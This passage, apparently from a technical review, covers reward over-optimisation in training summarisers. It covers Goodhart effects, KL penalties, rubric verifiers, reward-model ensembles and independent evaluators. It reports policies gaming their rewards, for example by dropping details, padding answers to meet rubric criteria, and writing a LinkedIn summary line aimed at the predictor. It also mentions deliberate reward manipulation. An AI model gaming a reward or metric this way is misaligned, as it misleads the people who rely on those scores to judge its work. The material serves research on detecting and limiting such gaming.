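In a comparison of three model sizes, the smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries too much, to half the length of the references, while the two larger ones changed the length of theirs only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger policies can satisfy both the reward and the penalty more easily. They also point out that the penalty depends on the imitation model, which was the same size as the policy in each case. A small imitation model may not give uninformative summaries a low enough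 probability for the penalty to discourage them.

### A minimum for the errors that the classifier misses

The two pass rates also show how often the classifier must be accepting summaries that people reject. Suppose it passes a share p of the summaries and people accept a share h, with p larger than h. Even if every summary that people accept is among those the classifier passes, these make up only h of the total. The remaining p − h must be summaries that people reject. People reject 1 − h altogether, so the share of rejected summaries that the classifier passes is at least

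(p − h)/(1 − h).

For the imitation model, this is (0.639 − 0.273)/(1 − 0.273), or 50%. For the weakly regularised model, it is (0.947 − 0.566)/(1 − 0.566), or 88%. For the strongly regularised model, it is 72%.

There is also a maximum, because the classifier can't pass more faulty summaries than it passes in total. The next table gives both limits per 100 summaries.

| Per 100 summaries | Imitation | Weakly regularised |
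|---|---|---|
| Rejected by raters | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Rejected by the classifier | 36.1 | 5.3 |
| Rejected by raters but passed by the classifier, at least | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| Rejected by raters but passed by the classifier, at most | 63.9 | 43.4 |

Training removed about 29 faulty summaries in every 100. But the number of faulty summaries that the classifier misses may not have fallen, since it could have been 38 both before and after training. That would be expected, because the reward gives the policy no reason to avoid an error that the classifier accepts. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct errors the classifier can't detect.

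The same classifier would therefore be of little use for screening the trained model's output. It rejects only 5.3% of the summaries, so it catches at most 12% of those that the raters would reject.

The 88% minimum depends on combining a pass rate from the full test set with human ratings of 100 summaries. If the classifier had passed only 90% of those 100, the minimum would be 77%. Disagreement between raters matters less, since counting only the 39 summaries that a majority rejected gives 86%.

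The raters' standard makes a larger difference. They had to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article. In 28 of the 39 rejected summaries, the only fault was a small invented detail, such as a name, number or job title that the article didn't give. For example, one article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. The classifier accepted most of these 28 summaries, possibly because it had learned such facts in training. If the raters had accepted all 28, they would have rejected only 11 summaries, and the minimum would have been (0.947 − 0.89)/0.11, or 52%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about small additions. Whether these matter depends on the reader, and a wrong job title in a news summary is less serious than a wrong dose in a medical one.

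### Consistency rewards in 2025 and 2026

Unsupported claims remain a problem in newer models. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, instructed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise clinical trials without adding anything to the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the lowest average score, 1.55.

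Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, use a consistency classifier to choose training examples rather than as a direct reward. When they tried metric scores as direct rewards, their models often lost abilities they had already learned unless both the summariser and the metric were large. This is consistent with the trouble Roit and colleagues had with a small policy.

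One method starts with two very similar summaries of the same document. SummaC, which is based on entailment, and SBERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, each pick the more faithful one. The pair is kept only if they agree, which they did for roughly 63% to 73% of pairs, and the summariser then trains on the remaining pairs with DPO. For BART, a 406-million-parameter summariser, this raised the score on AlignScore, a third metric not used in training, from 61.9 to 86.6 on XSum. Without the agreement requirement, the score reached only 78.5. For GPT-J on Reddit posts, however, dropping the requirement raised the score from 93.7 to 95.6.

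LLaMA-3.2, which started at 86.1 on XSum, gained only 2.6 points. AlignScore is also based on entailment, so it may miss some of the same errors as SummaC. No people rated the summaries, but ChatGPT compared the overall quality of 500 new summaries per dataset with that of summaries the models wrote before this training. The new summaries won fewer than half the comparisons in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, with win rates as low as 39%. ChatGPT's stated reasons suggested that it preferred the older summaries because they had more detail. Ye and colleagues think their summarisers had learned to leave out details to avoid mistakes, a tendency that also appeared with the entailment reward.

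One remedy is to reward completeness as well. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) does this for medical summaries with DocLens, a metric that checks individual claims for both grounding and omissions. Training improved both precision and recall on DocLens, and GPT-5, used as a separate judge, also found fewer omissions and fewer invented statements. But *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which trains on scores from the FineSurE metric, warns that a summariser may still overfit to the qualities its metric captures and neglect others.

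Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, did have people check the results. Their models turned a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. In place of an entailment classifier, they used MedCat, a program that identifies medical concepts in both texts and flags those in the summary that the source does not support. The language model revised its summary wherever MedCat had flagged something, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the revised version to the original.

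Two clinicians, who did not know which model had written each summary, independently marked the errors and then resolved their disagreements. For Llama-3.1-8B, they counted 29 errors before training and 15 after it. Ratings of relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model doesn't seem to have improved merely by leaving out important information. Training the same model to imitate clinicians' summaries instead raised the count to 57. Clinicians draw on more than the account of the stay when they write to patients, so training on their summaries, as on XSum's references, leads a model to include information that its source doesn't contain.

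These counts are small enough that a gap as large as the one between 29 and 15 would arise by chance about one time in twenty if errors occurred independently, and more often if they clustered in a few bad summaries. The 15 also comes from the best version of the method. If Seethakantha and colleagues chose that version by the same counts, the figure probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

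All of the improvement came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. The number of statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. One possible explanation is that MedCat matches concepts, so it can flag a drug that the source never mentions but may miss a false statement about a drug that it does mention. Yet when the model revised its summaries with MedCat's help, without further training, the clinicians found only one contradiction, and when it revised them with no detector, they found two. Revision could evidently remove contradictions, but the model trained on revised summaries did not learn to avoid them.

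## What happens to a score when a model is trained to raise it

The entailment classifier in the XSum experiments accepted far more of the trained model's summaries than human raters did. This can happen even when a classifier agrees well with readers on ordinary summaries, because developers check it on text from existing summarisers, and training gradually moves the policy towards text that the check didn't cover. If the classifier overrates some kind of summary, training makes that kind more common.

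Training on the entailment score did make summaries more faithful, so Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In practice, it matters how far training can go before the score stops being useful, and whether quality then levels off or falls.

### Lucky errors and unfamiliar text

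*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways a proxy can fail, and two of them explain most of what happens to summaries when a model is trained to raise the score.

One is the selection of lucky errors, or *regressional* Goodhart. Suppose a summary's score is its true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A program writes 16 summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is about 2.5 points above the mean, but only half of the excess is quality. The rest is luck. In general, the share that is real is

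variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The chosen summary scores 2.5 points above the mean, but only 1.25 points of that is better quality, and the rest is error in its favour. A perfect classifier would have found a summary 1.77 points better than the mean. Choosing from more candidates would still improve quality. Gao and colleagues prove that expected quality always rises with the score when quality and error are independent and normally distributed.

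If quality falls as the score rises, the most likely cause is that the model has started producing text unlike the reward model's training data, which is called *extremal* Goodhart. Suppose people compared summaries of 20 to 50 words and usually preferred the longer ones because they contained more. A reward model could learn that longer is better. It would be right about nearly every summary in its training data but would overrate a 300-word summary that repeats itself. More comparisons of 20- to 50-word summaries would reduce its random errors, but the 300-word summary would still be unlike anything it was trained on.

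A policy might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues didn't think the models they studied were capable of this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that are.

### Human preference rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues observed this rise and fall in human judgements in 2020. Their reward models were good by the standards of the time. On pairs of summaries from models trained on human feedback, where ROUGE did no better than chance, the reward models matched the labellers' choice 62% of the time. On news articles, which were not in its training data, the larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger model scored the original higher in 97% of cases.

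The reward model was also known to underrate improvements that shortened a summary. When labellers made such edits, it scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76% of the time.

To test how the amount of training affected summary quality, the team trained policies with different KL penalties on an earlier version of the reward model. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, people's preference for them fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became negatively correlated. One over-trained policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, whereas the film-review experiments set targets of 3 to 12 nats.

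ROUGE did worse as a target. When the researchers generated several summaries and kept the highest-scoring one, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Learning the reward from human choices therefore delayed the decline and raised the peak, but did not prevent over-optimisation.

A reward that eventually fails can still be very useful before then. People preferred the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length that lowered the figure by about 5 percentage points.

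### Fitting the curve

To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, much as the mock sentiment task did with a sentiment classifier's. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. The task was following written instructions of many kinds, so the results are not specific to summaries.

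The researchers optimised the proxy score by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n outputs and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes nothing inside the model, but it does change which outputs come out, and the resulting KL divergence has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be an output's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random output, every value of u is equally likely. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability density at u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over best-of-n outputs, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

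Choosing the best of 16 outputs gives a divergence of 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0, so extra candidates soon add very little divergence.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under best-of-n closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where R is the gain over the starting policy. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the gain disappears. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

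| d | KL, in nats | Rise, a·d | Loss, b·d² | True gain, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5 and falls to zero at d = a/b = 10. Beyond that, the outputs are worse than before optimisation. These constants are only for illustration, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would mean choosing from about 200 billion candidates. The experiment went up to d ≈ 3.2.

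The two constants correspond roughly to the two causes. The proxy score rises approximately in a straight line with d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and a to lucky errors, and b mostly to unfamiliar text. If the proxy score in this example rose by 1.5 per unit of d, it would gain 7.5 at d = 5, while the true gain would be 2.5. Lucky errors would account for half of the 5-point gap (0.5 × 5) and unfamiliar text for the other half (0.1 × 25). This interpretation is shaky because the team could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

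The formula for the true reward has better support, because the researchers chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different form, R(d) = d(a − b log d), which falls more slowly. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so two methods with equal KL divergence have not necessarily optimised the proxy equally hard.

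Larger proxies withstood optimisation better, and b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but both reached their best true reward at almost the same divergence.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods in the DPO family, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The trained models' win rates followed the reinforcement-learning formula surprisingly well. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

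All of these curves measure how much one model's judgement differs from another's. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, and their gold and proxy models had the same architecture. Their simulated labels also contained no mistakes, so their experiment leaves out the ways real labels can differ from what the researchers want.

### Labellers who preferred copying

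Ziegler and colleagues encountered that second gap when they trained summarisers on human choices. With 60,000 labels per dataset, their policy learned to copy, although nothing in the model's design favoured copying. On Reddit posts (TL;DR), 71% of the sentences in its summaries came word for word from the post, and on CNN/Daily Mail 98% came from the article.

Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the references, for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. They even preferred those three sentences to the policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

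Copying has an advantage, because a copied sentence is usually true. In the paper's own check of 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. The counts were 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so a policy that copied met their criteria.

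Ziegler and colleagues don't think this fully explains why copies beat human-written summaries. They suspect that some labellers simply looked for copied text, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is correct. Labellers and researchers seem to have had different standards. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

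Later evidence supports this suspicion for Reddit but not for news. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. The labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked. But on Reddit posts, copied sentences did badly. Posts often begin with a greeting or background, so the opening is seldom a good summary. The earlier labellers' 97% preference for it therefore probably came from a shortcut.

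The reward model in the earlier experiment had correctly learned what the labellers rewarded, so a better one trained on the same choices would have rewarded copying more reliably.

### A reward for being predictable

LinkedIn uses summaries of its members to help decide which job advertisements to show them. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write these summaries from a member's profile, searches and past applications. A larger language model reads the summary and a job advertisement and predicts whether the member will apply. The summariser's reward depends on that prediction.

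The researchers tried two versions of the reward. In the simpler one, the summariser gets 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the other, it gets the log odds that the predictor assigns to the correct answer, clipped to lie between −4 and 6. This second reward can still rise as the predictor becomes more certain of an answer it already gets right.

When the model was trained on log odds, its summaries narrowed to whatever made the label easy to predict, mostly the member's recent job-search activity. One example repeats several times that the member applies for cloud and database jobs, then adds, "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high". That sentence would be useless to someone who wanted to know about the member, and seems aimed at the predictor. When the model was trained on the simple reward, its summaries also described skills and experience.

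OpenAI's o1 model rated the summaries, and people checked its ratings. With the log-odds reward, accuracy was 84.7% and conciseness was 75%. With the simple reward, accuracy was 89.5% and conciseness was 94%. Coverage, the share of input sources that a summary reflects, hardly differed, at 80.1% with the log-odds reward and 80.7% with the simple one. The narrowing is visible in the printed example but not in the coverage scores, perhaps because a source counts as covered even if the summary mentions it only briefly.

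Both rewards also needed penalties to constrain the summariser. Without a length penalty, summaries grew rapidly, because a longer text is more likely to contain something that helps the predictor. Arora and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the square of the number of tokens above 150, which held the length steady. The summariser also began to append lists of jobs that the member might like, so they deducted a point whenever it wrote more than one paragraph.

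With those safeguards in place, the simple reward achieved its commercial purpose of improving LinkedIn's predictions of clicks and applications. The prediction system ranks a positive case above a negative one 74.3% of the time with its usual inputs and 76.9% with the new summaries. Summaries that improve predictions may not be good for readers, although 20 LinkedIn employees who rated summaries of themselves gave an average of 4.05 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

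### Rubrics checked against stronger judges

Many developers now replace a single score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way to answer medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

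At every checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit and counted how many of those credits all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected, start of training | New credits rejected, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 82.9% | 39% | 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 63% | 75% |
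| Strong | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout | |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout | |

A verifier that agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before training was thus wrong about most of what the policy later learned from it. Even with the strong verifier, up to about a quarter of new credits were wrong, although that share did not grow.

The share of bad credits would also rise if genuine improvements became rarer, so a rise alone doesn't prove that answers got worse. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

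The verifiers made familiar types of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, accepted a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The proportion of each type barely varied during training or between verifiers. An entailment classifier that passes a summary because most of its claims are supported would make a similar mistake.

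A separate test of the rubric itself had three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model's. When they applied the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The policy had learned to include more, which is what about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

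People did not judge these answers, the panel members could miss the same flaws as the verifiers, and each configuration had only one training run. Still, the reversal from 85.8% to at most 21.6% is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. It also occurred with a verifier that mostly applied the rubric correctly, and making a classifier more accurate does not make it measure qualities that its label leaves out.

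### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the classifier was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given divergence from the starting policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They add that this result may depend on their training settings. Arora and colleagues also used a KL penalty, with a very small coefficient of 0.001, and still had to penalise length separately.

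If the penalty is a brake, someone has to decide when to use it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given number of human comparisons can justify. In their simplified theory, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no policy can gain more than

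σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the number of comparisons sets a ceiling, and divergence beyond that ceiling brings no further gain.

Logarithms grow slowly, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. If p = 1, going from 60,000 to 120,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 3%.

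To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward achievable with each proxy grew roughly as √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better when the labels had no noise. Growth in proportion to √M fitted far worse.

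The returns to more labels of the same kind seem to diminish quickly. The theory's explanation for this is less secure, because it assumes that the policy learns nothing about other responses from comparisons. The experiment tested the proxies on new prompts, where any gain had to come from generalising. A developer can't calculate a KL limit from the formula, because p is unknown. The experiments also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

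Early stopping needs a warning sign other than the reward, because the reward usually keeps rising. In the runs with the weak verifier, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, long after the panel's scores had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable the same answers are when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 training steps of the panel's best score. The method needs written criteria to show the policy, which an ordinary sentiment or entailment classifier doesn't provide.

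### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an output that one of them overrates may not get a high score from the others. Suppose five models give one summary scores of 5, 1, 0, 0 and −1, and all five give another summary 0.8. The first summary has the higher mean, 1.0 against 0.8, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher by the median, 0.8 against 0, and by the mean minus the standard deviation, 0.8 against −1.1.

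Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles on Reddit summaries, on XSum summaries with an entailment reward, and on a chat assistant. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds. Unlike the entailment classifiers, the reward models trained on comparisons had an arbitrary zero point, so the researchers had to pull their scores towards a common zero for the median to be meaningful.

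On ordinary Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% at the largest size with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different copies each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy on one of them increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Accuracy on a standard test set is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will stay reliable when a policy is trained on it.

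Ensembles resisted over-optimisation better than single reward models, and the best ones combined reward models built on separately trained copies of the language model. Reward models built on the same copy shared many of its errors and tended to overrate the same outputs. However, training several language models from scratch takes a lot of compute, and most methods that need less give up some of the variety between models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several of these methods, including ensembles that share most of one network and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one.

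None of the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tried eliminated the problem. Summaries became too short when the reward was based on factual consistency and too wordy when it was based on people's judgements of quality. All the models in an ensemble had been trained on the same labels, so they all overrated short text in the first case and long text in the second. Taking the median score reduces the effect of one model's unusual error, but it can't correct an error that all five models make.

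### Collecting fresh labels

The most direct way to handle text unfamiliar to the reward model is to pause training, have people judge the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model on those judgements and continue. Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds raises the final true reward by b·d·log k compared with a single round. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round of d = 4 gives a gain of 1.2, and four rounds of d = 1 with new labels in between give 4.0.

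This is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula is also known to fail for very small d, so a developer can't keep dividing the rounds into smaller ones. In the same calculation, new labels don't reduce the lucky errors that a reflects.

Collecting new labels during training also doesn't fix faults in the labelling. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summariser online, but it still learned to copy, because the new labels favoured copying as the old ones had. Online collection even made bad labelling harder to correct, because by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers could already have gone into the reward model. The team concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches and check each batch before training on it, and Stiennon and colleagues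 did so the following year.

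## Testing with the classifier used in training, and with a different one

A developer can't rely on the classifier that supplied the reward to tell whether a summariser has trained for too long, because training distorts that classifier's score. A higher score means that the policy has learned to write text the classifier rates more highly, and a rise on new documents means that it has not just memorised its training examples. But the score can rise either because the summaries have improved or because they contain more of the errors that the classifier misses, so it is weak evidence of quality.

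### An exercise in making summaries less toxic

An exercise in *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, an online course by DeepLearning.AI and Amazon Web Services, uses the same classifier as the reward in training and as the evaluation metric. Learners take FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google that can already summarise everyday conversations, and train it to write less toxic summaries. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023) is a completed copy of the exercise, with the code and its output.

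The reward comes from a hate-speech classifier made by Meta. It has one output for "not hate" and one for "hate", and PPO trains the summariser to raise the first, with a KL penalty. To measure toxicity before and after training, the code loads a ready-made metric and gives it the name of the same classifier. The metric is simply that classifier's probability of "hate". The exercise tries it on two sentences:

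| Summary | "Not hate" output (the reward) | "Hate" output | Probability of "hate" (the metric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 tells Tommy that he "didn't like the movie" | 3.11 | −2.49 | 0.004 |
| Person 1 tells Tommy that the movie was "terrible, dumb and stupid" | −0.69 | 0.37 | 0.744 |

The probability depends only on the difference between the two outputs. For the first sentence, it is 1/(1 + e^(3.11 + 2.49)), or 0.004. The reward is the "not hate" output alone, so if both outputs rise by the same amount, the reward rises but measured toxicity does not fall.

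If the speaker did call the film terrible, dumb and stupid, the second summary is more faithful, but its reward is 3.8 points lower. The first summary leaves out how strongly the speaker felt, but it is still true, so an entailment classifier should accept both. The second isn't hate speech in any ordinary sense, since its target is a film. A policy trained on this reward would learn to tone down strong opinions, and the metric would score that as an improvement.

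In the exercise, the classifier receives the conversation and the summary together. It could in principle compare them, but it was trained only to detect hate in its input. Offensive words in the conversation therefore count against every summary of it, and the gap between two summaries' scores may be smaller than 3.8 points.

Fernando's run didn't lower toxicity scores even from the classifier used in training. The mean score on 11 test conversations was 0.030 before training and 0.043 after. If the two sets of scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Training used only 160 of about 8,000 available conversations.

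The code also prints the rewards for 20 test conversations. The reward rose for 8 of them and fell for 12, with an average change of +0.03 and a standard error of about 0.08. Fernando nevertheless calls the difference significant.

Other learners had similar trouble. In *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, a post on the course forum, Chris reported that mean toxicity rose from 0.027 before training to 0.044 after. This is only an anecdote, and a member of the course staff replied that some learners had seen the expected fall. But such a test is not very informative when the starting score is so low, because even perfect training could have lowered the mean by only 0.027, and the random choice of words in a few summaries can change it by nearly as much. In *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, slopez reported a 10% fall but no real improvement in the summaries.

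Individual summaries from Fernando's run show what the reward can and can't detect. The largest gain came in a conversation about giving up smoking, where the original summary mentioned rape and the new one did not. In another conversation, where a family discovers a burglary, the original summary was garbled but said someone had broken into the house. The new one said they found a television, a stereo and "some other items borrowed", and its reward was 0.2 points higher. With so little training, that wording may well be accidental, but more training on this reward would encourage such euphemisms.

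### Choosing a more independent evaluator

A second evaluator is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the classifier used in training. The table lists the main options, from least to most independent.

| Evaluator | What it can expose | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, new documents | Memorised training examples | All of the classifier's errors |
| Different model, same training labels | Peculiarities of one network | Faults in the labels and gaps in the examples |
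| Model with labels from another source | Faults in the original labels | Weaknesses that many models share |
| People who read the source | Most errors of any classifier | Errors that readers overlook or don't mind |

The order of the rows is only a rule of thumb. A model trained on new labels may still have been pretrained on much of the same text as the first. Human judges are not fully independent either if they belong to the group that supplied the training labels, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. But the differences between rows can be large. For example, people accepted far fewer of the summaries from Roit and colleagues' trained model than the entailment classifier did.

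Agreement between two evaluators is weak evidence if they make the same errors, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 may have done on the SEAHORSE summaries. Suppose classifiers A and B judge 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful summaries, and each classifies 80% of each kind correctly. If only A is used, 80% of the summaries it accepts are faithful. Adding B helps less if it misjudges the same summaries as A. In the third column of the next table, B repeats three-quarters of A's errors.

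| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries that both accept | 64 | 75 |
| Unfaithful summaries that both accept | 4 | 15 |
| Faithful share of the summaries that both accept | 94% | 83% |
| How often A and B agree | 68% | 90% |

B's agreement raises the share of faithful summaries from 80% to 94% if the two classifiers' errors are independent, but only to 83% if they share errors, even though they then agree far more often.

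Training on A's score makes the problem worse. After training, all 100 unfaithful summaries might contain errors of the kind that A accepts. If B's errors are independent of A's, B still accepts 20 of them, as it did before training. If B shares A's errors, it accepts 75, so its score rises sharply even though none of the 100 summaries has become faithful.

### Four evaluators for the same summarisers

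*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested summarisers of Reddit posts with evaluators at several of these levels. DPO ideally needs comparisons between outputs of the best policy, but the available human comparisons are between summaries that other models wrote. The paper's method addresses this mismatch.

The best policy multiplies each summary's original probability by e^(r/β), so its outputs can be imitated by filtering. The starting model writes 64 summaries of a post, and a program keeps each one with probability

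e^((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the summaries it hasn't yet kept. With β = 0.5, as in the main experiments, the program keeps the top summary for certain and keeps one that scores a point lower 14% of the time. It goes through the candidates until it has eight. The reward model then picks the better summary in each of several pairs, and the policy trains on those choices.

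The experiment compared this *rejection sampling* with ordinary DPO, which trains on the human comparisons directly, and with a version that takes pairs from the starting model without filtering. Four evaluators judged the results:

- The *proxy* was the reward model used in training, with 11 billion parameters.
- The *gold* model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, trained on the same human comparisons as the proxy.
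- The *judge* was a larger version of PaLM 2 that received written instructions and a few worked examples instead of training on the comparisons. It gave eight verdicts on each pair, four of them with the summaries in reverse order.
- Crowdworkers saw one summary from each of the three methods, rated each from 1 to 5, and chose the best.

The name "gold" is misleading here because both reward models were trained to predict the same human preferences. The gold model predicts 76% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 73% for the proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model supplied the labels, so its scores were correct by definition.

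The three automatic columns give the percentage of summaries that beat the human-written reference.

| Source of training pairs | Proxy | Gold | Judge | Chosen as best by people | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (DPO) | 84.4 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 21% | 3.84 |
| Starting model | 88.6 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 10% | 3.74 |
| Rejection sampling | 92.4 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 48% | 4.02 |

All four evaluators put rejection sampling first, which is good evidence that it produced better summaries. They disagree about second place. The three automatic evaluators rank the starting-model version above DPO, while people rank it last.

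The proxy labelled the training pairs for the starting-model version but not for DPO, so it would tend to score the starting-model version higher even if the summaries were no better. The gold model may share this tendency because it was trained on the same comparisons. This tendency doesn't explain the judge's ranking, although the judge scored the starting-model version and DPO only 1.3 points apart.

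The human result is also uncertain. Two methods that produce similar summaries can split the votes for "best", but that wouldn't affect the separate ratings, which give the same order. The gap between the ratings is only 0.1 points, and Liu and colleagues report no margin of error for it. The same disagreement appeared with a second loss function, but not on a chat task, where people also preferred the starting-model version to DPO.

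A comparison of loss functions shows more clearly what a gold model with the same training data can miss. One variant used the *hinge loss* from SLiC, which stops pushing two texts apart once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin. When trained directly on the human comparisons, it scored higher than DPO on both the proxy (86.9% against 84.4%) and the gold model (79.8% against 76.1%), but much lower with the judge (60.5% against 67.7%).

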